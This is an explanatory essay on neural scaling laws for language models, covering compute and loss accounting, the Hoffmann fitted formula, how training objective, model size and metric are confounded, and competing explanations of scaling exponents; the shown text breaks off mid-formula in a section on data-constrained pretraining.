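# What scaling curves show about the training objective and about model size

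## What a scaling curve measures, and what could count as evidence

A scaling curve is a graph of how well language models perform against how much went into making them. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers train a series of models from small to large, score them all in the same way and plot the scores. For some measures, the points lie so close to a smooth line that a formula fitted to the small models, called a scaling law, predicts the scores of the large ones. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, cite a case in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models that had used a thousandth of its compute. Researchers also use the curves to argue about whether their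 shape reflects what developers trained the models to do, how large the models are, or how their performance was measured.

### Parameters, tokens and compute

The horizontal axis usually shows one of three quantities. The parameter count, N, is the number of values in the model that training adjusts. D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, C is approximately 6ND. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the factor of six by counting the operations per parameter for each token. To process a token, the model multiplies a value by each parameter and adds the product to a sum, which makes two operations. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about twice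 as many, which adds four. The count leaves out some operations that increase with the length of the text the model is processing, but they make little difference. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) counts operations in more detail for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and reports totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND.

Papers also differ in how they count the parameters, N. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, while Hoffmann and colleagues counted them. The difference hardly matters for large models but can matter for small ones. The smallest model in *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) has 70 million parameters in all, with fewer than 19 million outside the embeddings.

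With a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to be trained on less text. The compute-optimal size is the parameter count that gives the best score for that amount of compute. From more than 400 training runs, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, that ratio is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget, and developers often use far more tokens per parameter to get a small model that is cheap to run. A curve plotted against compute therefore depends on how the compute was split between model size and training text.

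### Loss, perplexity and logarithmic axes

The usual score on the vertical axis is cross-entropy. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its penalty is −ln p, in units called nats. The penalty is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is one half, and 1.39 when p is one quarter. Cross-entropy is the average penalty over many tokens. Training lowers it on the training text. Researchers then compute it on similar text they held back, and the result is called the pretraining loss.

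Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A model that gave one token a probability of one half and the next a probability of one quarter has an average loss of 1.04 and a perplexity of 2.83, which means it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 2.83 tokens. Loss and perplexity rank models identically, but their curves differ in shape because a given drop in loss always divides perplexity by the same factor. Both are averages per token, so they also depend on how the tokeniser splits the text.

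Many scaling laws are power laws, of the form y = k/x^α. Multiplying x by ten divides y by 10^α, whatever the starting value of x. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log k − α log x, so the curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The exponent α sets the line's slope, and the coefficient k sets its height.

### The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues

A pure power law falls towards zero, and the loss on real text cannot, since most sentences could go on in more than one way. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore fitted a sum of three terms:

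L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor of the text would incur. The second term is the extra loss of a model with only N parameters, which can only approximate the ideal predictor even when perfectly trained. The last term is the extra loss from training on a finite sample of text for a finite number of steps. The formula adds these two extra losses, so more text lowers the loss by the same amount at every model size. *Skaling* (2026) drops that assumption and couples N with D.

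The split rests on an exact identity, which *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives as cross-entropy equals the entropy of the data plus a divergence. The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones and is zero only when they match. The entropy depends only on the data, as *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) also points out. It is less certain that the *fitted* E equals that entropy. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) named the two parts irreducible and reducible loss in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. To treat the irreducible loss as the entropy, they had to assume that an infinitely large transformer with unlimited data would match the data exactly. They could not get a meaningful estimate of the entropy for language, even from the largest models of the time.

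The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, and for another with ten times as much of both, they give:

| | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 10 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Model-size term, A/N^α | 0.35 | 0.16 |
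| Data term, B/D^β | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Total loss (nats per token) | 2.58 | 2.13 |
| Perplexity | 13.2 | 8.4 |
| Compute, 6ND (operations) | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 × 10²² |

Increasing compute a hundredfold lowers the loss by 0.45 nats. This cuts the total loss by about a sixth and halves the reducible part, from 0.89 to 0.44. These figures use the published constants, which are rounded and came from a fit that stopped too early. The corrected constants in *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) give total losses of 2.53 and 2.13. On logarithmic axes, the total loss curve bends as it nears the irreducible loss E, while the reducible loss curve is nearly straight, which is why Henighan and colleagues plotted the reducible loss for most kinds of data. How straight that curve looks depends partly on the value chosen for E.

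### The objective and the target

The formula has no symbol for the training text or the test used to evaluate the models, but its five fitted constants depend on both. To see the effects of the text and the test, one has to separate four choices that go into every point on a scaling curve.

A training objective consists of a loss function, the formula that scores each prediction during training, and the data over which training averages those scores. The developer chooses both. The common description "next-token prediction" names only the loss function. A model trained on novels and a model trained on Python code may have the same loss function but different objectives. The loss function can also change while the text stays the same. In distillation, a small model learns from the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gives to every possible next token, instead of from the single token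 that came next.

The evaluator then chooses the target, which consists of the test items and a metric, the rule that turns the model's outputs on those items into a score. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) defines a skill in much this way, starting from a dataset and the metric applied to it. A hundred questions scored by the share of right answers are a different target from the same questions scored by the probability the model gave to each right answer.

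Pretraining loss is a special case because its test items come from the same source as the training data and its metric is the loss function. Changing the training data therefore normally changes what is measured too, which makes the effects of the two easy to confuse. Henighan and colleagues used one loss function throughout and listed exponents for model size of 0.07 on language and 0.24 on images of 8 by 8 pixels. Because the loss function was constant, this large difference in steepness must involve the data. But the image models were both trained and tested on images, so the exponents alone do not show whether the training data or the test data made the curve steeper. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, note that the losses of models trained on different text are averages over different distributions, and that a fair comparison needs a common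 set of validation text.

### Why one family of models is not enough

Most scaling curves come from a single model family, a set of models built the same way at several sizes. In Pythia, an unusually well-controlled example, Biderman and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same public text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens each. The models differ only in size and in settings that normally change with size, such as the learning rate, so a difference in score between two of them is an effect of size or of those settings.

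However, it is an effect of size *under that objective*. Every model in the series has the same loss function and the same data, so the curve cannot show how much the objective contributed to its shape, which could be anything from nothing to nearly everything. König and colleagues define the effect of a change to a training recipe as the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it, and a single model family provides only one of those two outcomes. Training the larger models on more text does not help if the text comes from the same mixture.

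In some model families, the training objective changes along with size. These families are worse evidence because a difference between models could come from either change. According to *Gemma 2* (2024), Google trained the smaller Gemma 2 models by distillation, so a curve from them to the largest model combines models trained with different loss functions. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that Meta similarly made the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models by cutting down larger models and then training them by distillation.

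Comparing published model families adds variation, but that variation is uncontrolled. Newer families need much less compute to reach a given benchmark score. Better architectures could explain this, but König and colleagues point to evidence that developers have also increasingly tuned their data towards benchmark tasks over the same years. Because architecture and data have changed together, each is a confounder for the other, meaning that it varies with the supposed cause and could produce the effect by itself. Observation alone cannot determine whether architecture or data was responsible.

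Here is an invented example of what would count as evidence. Suppose a laboratory trains four models with the same architecture, loss function and number of training tokens. It trains two on web text and two on an even mixture of web text and code. It then gives all four the same two tests and scores each test by the percentage of right answers.

| Training data | Parameters | Quiz questions | Coding problems |
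|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 1 billion | 30 | 10 |
| Web text | 10 billion | 50 | 15 |
| Web text and code | 1 billion | 25 | 20 |
| Web text and code | 10 billion | 45 | 45 |

How much coding scores rise with model size depends on the training data. With code in the data, the larger model scores 25 points higher on the coding problems than the smaller one. For the two models trained on web text, the same increase in size adds 20 points on the quiz but only 5 on the coding problems. Someone who had only those two models might well conclude, wrongly, that coding ability is hard to get from scale.

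To isolate size, one compares two models of different sizes with the same training data on the same test. To isolate the objective, one keeps the size and the test fixed and changes the training data. At 10 billion parameters, adding code lowers the quiz score by 5 points and raises the score on the coding problems by 30. Because the loss function is the same throughout, these changes come from the data in particular. To isolate the target, one gives the same models both tests. The raw scores mean little, since one test may be harder, but the gains can be compared, and for the web-text models they are 20 points and 5. Isolating the metric takes even less work, since it only requires scoring the existing answers a second time.

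None of these comparisons shows whether the objective affects the *shape* of the curve. That takes four scores, one for each combination of model size and objective. On the quiz, size adds 20 points under either objective, so the change of data lowers the curve without altering its slope. On the coding problems, size adds 5 points with web text and 25 with the mixed data, so the slope depends on the data. If the laboratory had trained only the small web-text model and the large mixed-data model, it would have seen coding scores rise from 10 to 45 but could not have separated the effect of size from that of data. The split also depends on which is changed first. Changing size first attributes 5 points to size and 30 to data, while changing data first attributes 25 to size and 10 to data.

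Some experiments do have this design. Biderman and colleagues trained a second Pythia series, with identical architectures, on a copy of the text from which they had removed near-duplicates, and found no clear benefit. Removing the duplicates also changed how often the models saw the text, because only 207 billion tokens remained and the models went through them about one and a half times. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) varies the data, the tokeniser, the architecture and several other parts of the recipe separately. These comparisons also assume equally good tuning at every size, which is hard to achieve. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters and could see no scaling law when they tried only four settings per size, but obtained an accurate one with 256.

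Most controlled comparisons are small because of cost, and a difference between two objectives at 1 billion parameters may not persist at 100 billion. König and colleagues call this a question of external validity, which only further runs at the larger scale can answer. They treat construct validity, whether a test measures the ability its name suggests, as a separate question.

Researchers disagree about what gives the same scaling curves their shape. Some, following Kaplan and colleagues, attribute it to scale, acting through general mechanisms that depend little on the details of the model. Others attribute it to the training objective, and above all to the statistical structure of the data. A third group attributes much of it to the metric, because changing the scoring rule can turn a sudden jump into a gradual rise. The most sceptical doubt that the fits can support any of these explanations,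 and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) acknowledges that the functional form may be an artefact of the fitting.

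## The view that scale and general mechanisms set the shape

Kaplan and colleagues made the classic case that a scaling curve reflects model size, data and compute. They trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on WebText2, a collection of web pages linked from Reddit. Loss fell as a power of parameters, data or compute when the other two were plentiful. The exponents were 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute, so doubling the parameter count multiplied the loss by about 0.95.

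The model's shape mattered much less. A transformer's width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, and its depth is the number of layers that revise the list in turn. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of a similarly large model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other web pages. The loss was higher there than on WebText2, but by a nearly constant amount, so the curves ran almost parallel. All the models were trained on WebText2, so the parallel curves show only that the slope hardly depends on which of these texts is used for the test. They don't show how training on different text would have affected the slope.

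Kaplan and colleagues measured their exponents but did not derive them. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) propose deriving the exponents of today's language models from a few general mechanisms. They argue that the exponents stay the same across a wide range of data and architectures, and that only the coefficients change. The older and more common theories derive the exponents from power laws in the data.

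### Three proposed mechanisms

The first mechanism concerns training time. A language model gives every possible next token a score, or logit, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total. When the next token is nearly certain, as it often is in text, the model has to push that token's logit far above the others to give it a probability near 1. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, using a one-layer network that learns to imitate a fixed "teacher" network.

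The student network soon finds roughly the right direction for its weights, and after that it mainly has to spread its logits further apart. Let β be the size of that spread. When β is large, the student is nearly certain about most inputs, and the remaining loss comes from inputs where the two leading tokens are almost tied, within a gap of about 1/β. The share of such inputs is proportional to 1/β, and so is the loss. Training changes β at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, which is proportional to 1/β². Therefore:

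dβ/dτ ∝ 1/β², so β³ ∝ τ, β ∝ τ^(1/3) and loss ∝ τ^(−1/3)

Here τ is training time, measured as the sum of the step sizes (learning rates) of all steps. Each halving of this part of the loss takes seven times as long as all the training before it, because the signal that drives learning fades as the model improves. When the teacher's probabilities were nearly flat, the loss fell roughly exponentially rather than as a power law. Developers usually train on each piece of text once, so the amount of data, D, grows roughly in proportion to τ, and Liu and Gore write this term as D^(−1/3).

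The second mechanism concerns width. A model represents many more features of text than it has dimensions, so the directions representing them must overlap, which is called superposition. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, point out that when many vectors share a space of m dimensions, their squared overlaps shrink as 1/m. In their toy model, loss also fell as 1/m for many different distributions of feature frequency, but only under strong superposition. When the model represented just the most frequent features, without overlap, the exponent depended on the feature frequencies in the data. The researchers found strong superposition in four families of open models, which puts those models in the 1/m regime.

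*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each layer turns the list of numbers that represents a token. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the middle layers turned the lists for 99.6% of tokens by small, similar angles. In deeper Pythia models, the angles were proportionally smaller. The paper's proposed explanation is that the middle layers make similar estimates with partly independent errors. Averaging independent errors across ℓ layers divides the mean squared error by ℓ, which gives a loss proportional to 1/ℓ. A rival explanation is that the layers follow one smooth path in ever finer steps. In toy networks, this produced a loss proportional to 1/ℓ³ after long training. Successive updates in real models are only weakly correlated, which counts against a smooth path, but this evidence for the depth law is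 indirect.

### From width and depth to parameters and compute

Liu and Gore add the three terms to the irreducible loss, which they write as L₀:

L = c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

The width is m, the depth is ℓ, and each c is a coefficient that can vary with the data and architecture. The formula is expected to hold only for large, well-trained models, where interactions between the terms are small.

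A standard transformer has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters outside its embeddings. In each layer, attention, the part that gathers information from other tokens, has 4m² parameters, and the rest of the layer has 8m². With N fixed, a wider model must have fewer layers: ℓ = N/(12m²). The depth term then becomes 12c_ℓm²/N, which rises with width while the width term c_m/m falls. Their sum is smallest where its derivative with respect to m is zero:

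c_m/m² = 24c_ℓm/N, so m³ = c_mN/(24c_ℓ)

The best width therefore grows as N^(1/3), and so does the best depth, N/(12m²). Since one term is proportional to 1/m and the other to 1/ℓ, both fall as N^(−1/3), and a single term can replace them:

L = c_D/D^(1/3) + c_N/N^(1/3) + L₀

The best ratio of width to depth, c_m/(2c_ℓ), is the same at every size.

The compute law follows in the same way. With C = 6ND fixed, a larger N means a smaller D, so the size term falls as N^(−1/3) while the data term rises as N^(1/3). Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at D/N = (c_D/c_N)³. Because this ratio is constant, the best N and the best D both grow as C^(1/2), and each term falls as C^(−1/6). A hundredfold increase in compute would leave 46% of the reducible loss, close to the half that Hoffmann and colleagues' constants give.

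Much of the apparent disagreement about steepness comes from whether researchers subtract the irreducible loss before measuring the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.050 for compute, much smaller than 1/6, but they fitted the total loss with no irreducible term. Over a hundredfold increase in compute, the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues give an exponent of about 0.04 for the total loss and about 0.15 for the reducible part.

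### How well the formula fits

Liu and Gore tested the formula on three model families: Pythia, Chinchilla (the models of Hoffmann and colleagues), and Farseer, which other researchers designed independently. They mostly fixed the exponents at the predicted values and fitted the coefficients, but also ran fits with free exponents as a check. The table gives the exponents from those free fits, followed by two ratios that are determined by the coefficients rather than by the theory.

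| | Predicted | Pythia | Chinchilla | Farseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent for time or data | 0.33 | 0.31 to 0.37 | 0.34 ± 0.01 | 0.35 ± 0.01 |
| Exponent for width | 1 | – | 0.87 ± 0.06 | – |
| Exponent for depth | 1 | – | 0.97 ± 0.20 | – |
| Exponent for parameters | 0.33 | – | – | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
| Best width divided by depth | varies | 37 ± 7 | 64 ± 6 | – |
| Best tokens per parameter | varies | 60 ± 38 | 36 ± 2 | 21.3 ± 0.5 |

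The time exponent has the best support. For Pythia, Liu and Gore computed the loss at 13 points during each of the eight models' training, and when they subtracted each model's final level, the curves coincided. The width and depth laws have weaker support. The Pythia fit has three adjustable constants for only six models, because Liu and Gore left out the two smallest, and they concede that the family's narrow range of sizes makes the width and depth results less conclusive. In Farseer, width and depth grow in exact proportion, so no fit can separate their effects. The remaining evidence is from Chinchilla, where the width exponent is two error margins below 1.

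Liu and Gore also dropped the 10 of 245 Chinchilla runs with the least data and the 80 of 404 Farseer runs with the highest loss, because their formula applies only to well-trained models. But they chose how many runs to drop by minimising the uncertainty of a fit that already used the predicted exponents, which biases the test somewhat towards their hypothesis. Hoffmann and colleagues and Besiroglu and colleagues also fitted the Chinchilla runs, and found data exponents of 0.28 and 0.37 respectively. Both are near one third, but after a hundredfold increase in data, 28% of the data term would remain with the first exponent and 18% with the second.

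Liu and Gore explain why shape mattered so little to Kaplan and colleagues by arguing that the loss is nearly flat around the best shape. Under their formula, any ratio of width to depth from about 20 to 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5%. However, the 6-layer model of Kaplan and colleagues had a ratio of about 715. With the Chinchilla coefficients, the formula predicts that its loss would be about 0.29 nats higher than that of the 48-layer model, which is more than a tenth of the total loss, but the measured gap was within 3%. The two sets of models were trained on different text, and six layers may be too few for a formula meant for large depths. Even so, the comparison suggests that the depth term does not extend to unusual shapes.

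The best number of tokens per parameter is also fragile because it depends on the cube of a ratio of coefficients. The figure of 36 for Chinchilla comes from fitting width and depth separately. When Liu and Gore fitted the parameter count directly to the same runs, c_N was 14% higher, which would lower that figure to about 24.

### What fixed exponents leave to the objective

Even on this view, the training objective helps set the curve's shape. In their paper on peaked distributions, Liu and colleagues attribute the one-third exponent to the combined effect of softmax and cross-entropy on peaked targets. In their account, the type of loss function matters, as does one broad property of the data, since flat targets produce no power law. They suggest that a future model might avoid the slow decline in loss by narrowing down groups of tokens in stages, without producing probabilities over the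 whole vocabulary at once.

*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) revised the account a few months later. Attention also uses softmax to weight earlier tokens, and in trained models many of these weightings are sharply peaked. Late in Pythia's training, the logits inside attention kept growing at about the predicted rate after the output logits had stopped growing. The paper also proves that, for a student aligned with its teacher, the relation between loss and logit spread holds for any loss function that meets mild conditions, such as being zero only when the two distributions match.

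To test whether the time exponent depends on cross-entropy, researchers trained a 160-million-parameter model to match a teacher's output logits by mean squared error, which bypasses the softmax at the output. The spread of the output logits levelled off, but some attention logits kept growing, and the tail of the loss curve still had an exponent near one third. Cross-entropy is therefore probably not essential to the time exponent. Diffusion language models, which learn to restore corrupted text, also have similar slopes despite using a different loss function. However, the squared-error experiment covered only one model size, so it doesn't show how loss falls as parameters are added. The data still matter, because the text must contain patterns that are easier to predict with sharply focused attention.

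If the exponents are fixed, the steepness of the reducible loss does not depend on which text the models learned from. Two training sets would give parallel lines on logarithmic axes, but the lines could differ in height. With an exponent of one third, doubling the data coefficient c_D means a developer needs eight times as much text to reach the same loss. The steepness of the *total* loss could also differ, since the irreducible loss depends on the text.

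The coefficients measured so far do not isolate the effect of data. Liu and Gore obtained a c_D of 2,178 ± 421 for Pythia and 918 ± 6 for Farseer, but the two model families differ in much more than their training text. Liu and Gore suspect that Pythia's large, constant batch size (the amount of text per training step) explains part of the gap. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that the coefficients in their own laws depended on the tokeniser and had no fundamental meaning. Liu and Gore call for measuring the coefficients while changing only the data or only the architecture.

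They also limit the claim to later in training, and accept that the exponent may depend on the statistics of the text early on, when the model's predictions are still fairly flat. They present fixed exponents as a hypothesis that needs more verification and expect that sufficiently different models could have other exponents.

### Whether the optimiser changes the exponent

If general mechanisms fix the exponent, it should not depend on the optimiser, the rule that turns the slope of the loss into a change to each parameter. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, found that the exponent can depend on the optimiser. They used random-feature regression, a simplified model in which a network computes N fixed random functions of its input, called features, and training adjusts only the weights that combine them. Their inputs varied a great deal in some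 directions and very little in others, following a power law. They compared five optimisers at eight sizes, from 25 to 5,000 features, and fitted the exponents to the results at the five largest sizes.

With a spread of variation considered typical of language, plain gradient descent gave an exponent of 0.118 ± 0.066. The full natural gradient, which corrects for the differences between directions, gave 0.314 ± 0.023. Gradient descent learns the high-variance directions first and may run out of steps before it learns the rest. Correcting for the imbalance lets a larger model use its extra features. When the inputs varied more evenly, the gap between the two exponents shrank from 0.195 to 0.055.

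These exponents reflect a limited training budget. The natural-gradient version solved for the best weights directly, whereas gradient descent stopped after 2,000 steps. At 5,000 features, gradient descent's loss was still about 86% above the best attainable, and this gap grew with size, flattening the curve. Ramani and Jain acknowledge that part of the difference in exponents comes from this unfinished training. Developers also do not train language models with plain gradient descent. The stand-ins for two optimisers they do use, AdamW and the newer Muon, gave exponents of 0.163 ± 0.069 and 0.308 ± 0.026, respectively.

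Ramani and Jain doubt that the result carries over to large models. If Muon gave a steeper curve, its advantage should grow with model size, but in the language-model experiments they cite, the advantage shrank from about 1.4 times the efficiency of AdamW at 100 million parameters to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. One explanation they favour is that real networks also learn their features, which may correct the imbalance without the optimiser's help. Their model also has no softmax and minimises squared error, so it lacks the mechanism behind the one-third exponent.

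Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling*, studied the same question in a one-layer softmax network. They split the loss into a part due to logits that are still too small and a part due to weights that point in the wrong direction. Under plain stochastic gradient descent, both parts fell with an exponent near one third. Under Adam, the optimiser from which AdamW derives, the first part fell faster (0.48) and the second much more slowly (0.08), so no single power law described a training run. But when they chose the best learning rate and batch size for each amount of data, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.341 under both optimisers. Five other optimisers also gave exponents near one third, one of them only when the batch size was tuned as well as the learning rate.

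The best learning rate for Adam fell as the amount of data grew. A series of models trained at one fixed rate could therefore have a different slope from a well-tuned series, even with the same loss function and data. Lee and colleagues note that their network has a single layer and no weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small and so might interfere with the growth of the logits.

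The most direct evidence comes from real language models. In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with five optimisers. When they fitted each optimiser separately, the data exponents ranged from 0.24 for Scion to 0.38 for AdamW, and the parameter exponents from 0.34 to 0.49. These differences are hard to trust, because removing a single run could shift an exponent and its coefficient together while barely changing the curve. The researchers then used AdamW's exponents for every optimiser and fitted only how much each one rescales the effective amounts of data and parameters. This version matched the individual runs less closely. But when fitted to models below 1 billion parameters, it predicted the losses at 1.5 billion with less than half the error of the separate fits.

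The formula with equal exponents predicts better, which means that a change of coefficient accounts for most of the optimiser's effect at these sizes. Muon acted like a 2.08-fold increase in training text in one model family and a 1.41-fold increase in the other, and hardly changed the effective number of parameters in either. The exponents may still differ, because a formula with fewer adjustable constants can also predict better by being less likely to fit noise.

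## The view that the objective and its data set the shape

Training rewards a model for whatever lowers its loss, and the training data determine how much each piece of knowledge lowers it. Knowing that "the" often follows "of" helps on every page, while knowing the boiling point of bromine almost never helps. On this view, a growing model learns the common patterns first and then rarer ones, so the steepness of its scaling curve depends on how quickly the frequency of patterns in its data falls from the most common to the rarest. Different data should then change the exponents, whereas Liu and Gore expect only the coefficients to change.

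### Exponents that differ by application

In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) used roughly 50 years of processor time to measure how error falls with the amount of training data. They cut each training set into subsets, each about twice as large as the last. They then looked for the best model size for each subset and scored all the models on the same held-out examples. The error fell as a power law in every field they tried, but the exponents differed widely.

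| Task | Score | Exponent for data | Score after doubling the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | Cross-entropy | 0.066 | 96% |
| Predicting the next character | Cross-entropy | 0.094 | 94% |
| Translating German into English | Wrong tokens | 0.128 | 92% |
| Transcribing speech | Wrong characters | 0.299 | 81% |
| Classifying images | Right label not ranked first | 0.309 | 81% |
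| Classifying images | Right label not in the top five | 0.488 | 71% |

Within each field, the model's design hardly affected the exponent. Two different kinds of recurrent network, which read text one token at a time, had exponents within about 1% of each other on next-word prediction. Switching the optimiser from stochastic gradient descent to Adam lowered the character models' curve by about 5% but left its exponent almost unchanged. Hestness and colleagues found nothing that improved the exponent for a given task, and concluded that it probably depends on the problem or the distribution of the data.

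Comparisons between fields are harder to interpret than comparisons within them, because the score changes along with the data. The two rows for images come from the same models, but changing the score alone shifts the exponent by 0.18, more than the gap between word prediction and translation. Hestness and colleagues also fitted these lines without an irreducible term. Text can usually continue in many ways, while most recordings have one correct transcript, so irreducible loss is probably a larger share of the total for language than for speech. That would flatten the language curves even if the reducible parts were equally steep.

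### Small exponents from rare items

Earlier theory mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, which are typical of a model with a fixed number of parameters and plenty of data. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, looked for the simplest learner that could produce smaller ones. His learner only memorises. It sees items from an endless list, each with a fixed label, and gets an item right if it has met that item before. If item i turns up with probability θᵢ, the expected error after n examples is:

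error = Σ θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)ⁿ

The factor (1 − θᵢ)ⁿ is the chance that item i has not appeared yet, and θᵢ is the chance that it comes next. Now suppose that the item in position i has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+a). This is a power law of the kind that word frequencies roughly follow, known as Zipf's law. After n examples, the learner has probably met every item with a frequency above 1/n, which takes it down the list to about position n^(1/(1+a)). The items beyond a given position have a combined probability proportional to that position raised to the power −a. Therefore:

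error ∝ n^(−a/(1+a))

With a = 0.1, the exponent is 0.09, close to the value for the character models. If the frequencies fall exponentially down the list, the exponent is 1. In this model, a power law alone is therefore weak evidence about the data, but a *small* exponent suggests a long tail of rare items.

The learner's main weakness is that it cannot generalise, so it would fail on a new sum even after memorising a million others. Hutter offered it as a toy model and had no indication that the results would carry over to other kinds of model.

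### Skills learned in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, replace memorised items with skills, which they call quanta. A skill might be recalling a fact or continuing a numbered list. They assume that a model either has a skill or lacks it, that models first learn the skills that lower the training loss most, and that the frequencies with which skills are needed to predict the data follow a power law.

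Let the k-th skill have a frequency proportional to k^−(1+a), and suppose that each skill lowers the loss by the same amount wherever the text calls for it. After n skills, the reducible loss is proportional to the share of tokens that need a skill the model still lacks:

reducible loss ∝ Σ k^−(1+a) over all k > n ≈ ∫ₙ^∞ k^−(1+a) dk = n^−a/a

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the exponent for parameters is a. If the model needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, the last skill it learns from D examples is the one for which D·k^−(1+a) just reaches that number. So n grows as D^(1/(1+a)), and the exponent for data is a/(1+a), the same as Hutter's.

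The data exponent must therefore be smaller than the parameter exponent, but published fits disagree about this. In Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, the data exponent is the smaller of the two, at 0.28, though the model would predict 0.25. It is the larger in Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected fit to the same runs and in Kaplan and colleagues' results. Michaud and colleagues judge the published exponents too messy to settle the matter.

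The first test of the model used an artificial problem with known skills. Each input named one of 500 subtasks and supplied 100 random bits, and the network had to report whether the number of ones among three bits specific to that subtask was odd or even. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law with a = 0.4. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, roughly in order of frequency. The average loss still fell smoothly, which shows that a smooth curve can be an average over many sudden drops.

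The predicted exponents were less accurate. Loss fell with training steps with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29. One reason is that the networks learned rare subtasks faster than expected, with learning time growing as frequency to the power −0.81 instead of −1. The optimiser may explain this. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in toy models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, the time needed to learn a skill was roughly inversely proportional to its frequency. Under an optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient component, a rare skill never took more than about twice as long as a common one, because it made rapid progress as soon as the common skill stopped dominating the updates. Adam, which Michaud and colleagues used, fell in between. The data can thus set the order in which skills are learned, while the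 optimiser affects the timing and therefore the exponent for training steps.

#### Looking for skills in language models

Real text has no list of skills to check against, so Michaud and colleagues examined the Pythia models' loss on individual tokens. The loss dropped abruptly at one model size on some tokens, but improved at several sizes on most. They suggest that the tokens with gradual improvement draw on many skills at once, but acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. With only one training run per size, some of the abrupt drops could be noise.

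They then tried to identify the skills. For 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, they computed how the loss on each token would change with each parameter, and grouped the tokens with similar patterns. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing numerical sequences. If the groups correspond to skills, their sizes should fall with rank as a power law with exponent 1 + a, where a is the exponent with which loss falls as model size grows. For the first six Pythia models, a was 0.083, which predicts an exponent of 1.08 for the group sizes. The measured exponent was about 1.24.

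Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two values are compatible. But that uncertainty allows a to range from about 0.04 to 0.44, which includes one third. The same method returned about 1.1 on the artificial problem, where the correct value was 1.4. Also, the expected value of 1.08 comes from the slope of the total loss, while the theory concerns the reducible loss, which falls more steeply. The grouping is suggestive evidence for skills but hardly constrains the exponent.

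A more precise test comes from the formula that the skill model implies when both parameters and data are limited. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on four amounts of text, from 100 to 400 million tokens, and tuned how often each model went over its text. Contrary to the additive formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, extra text helped larger models more. The skill model expects this, since a small model has no room for the extra skills:

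L = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+a)))^a

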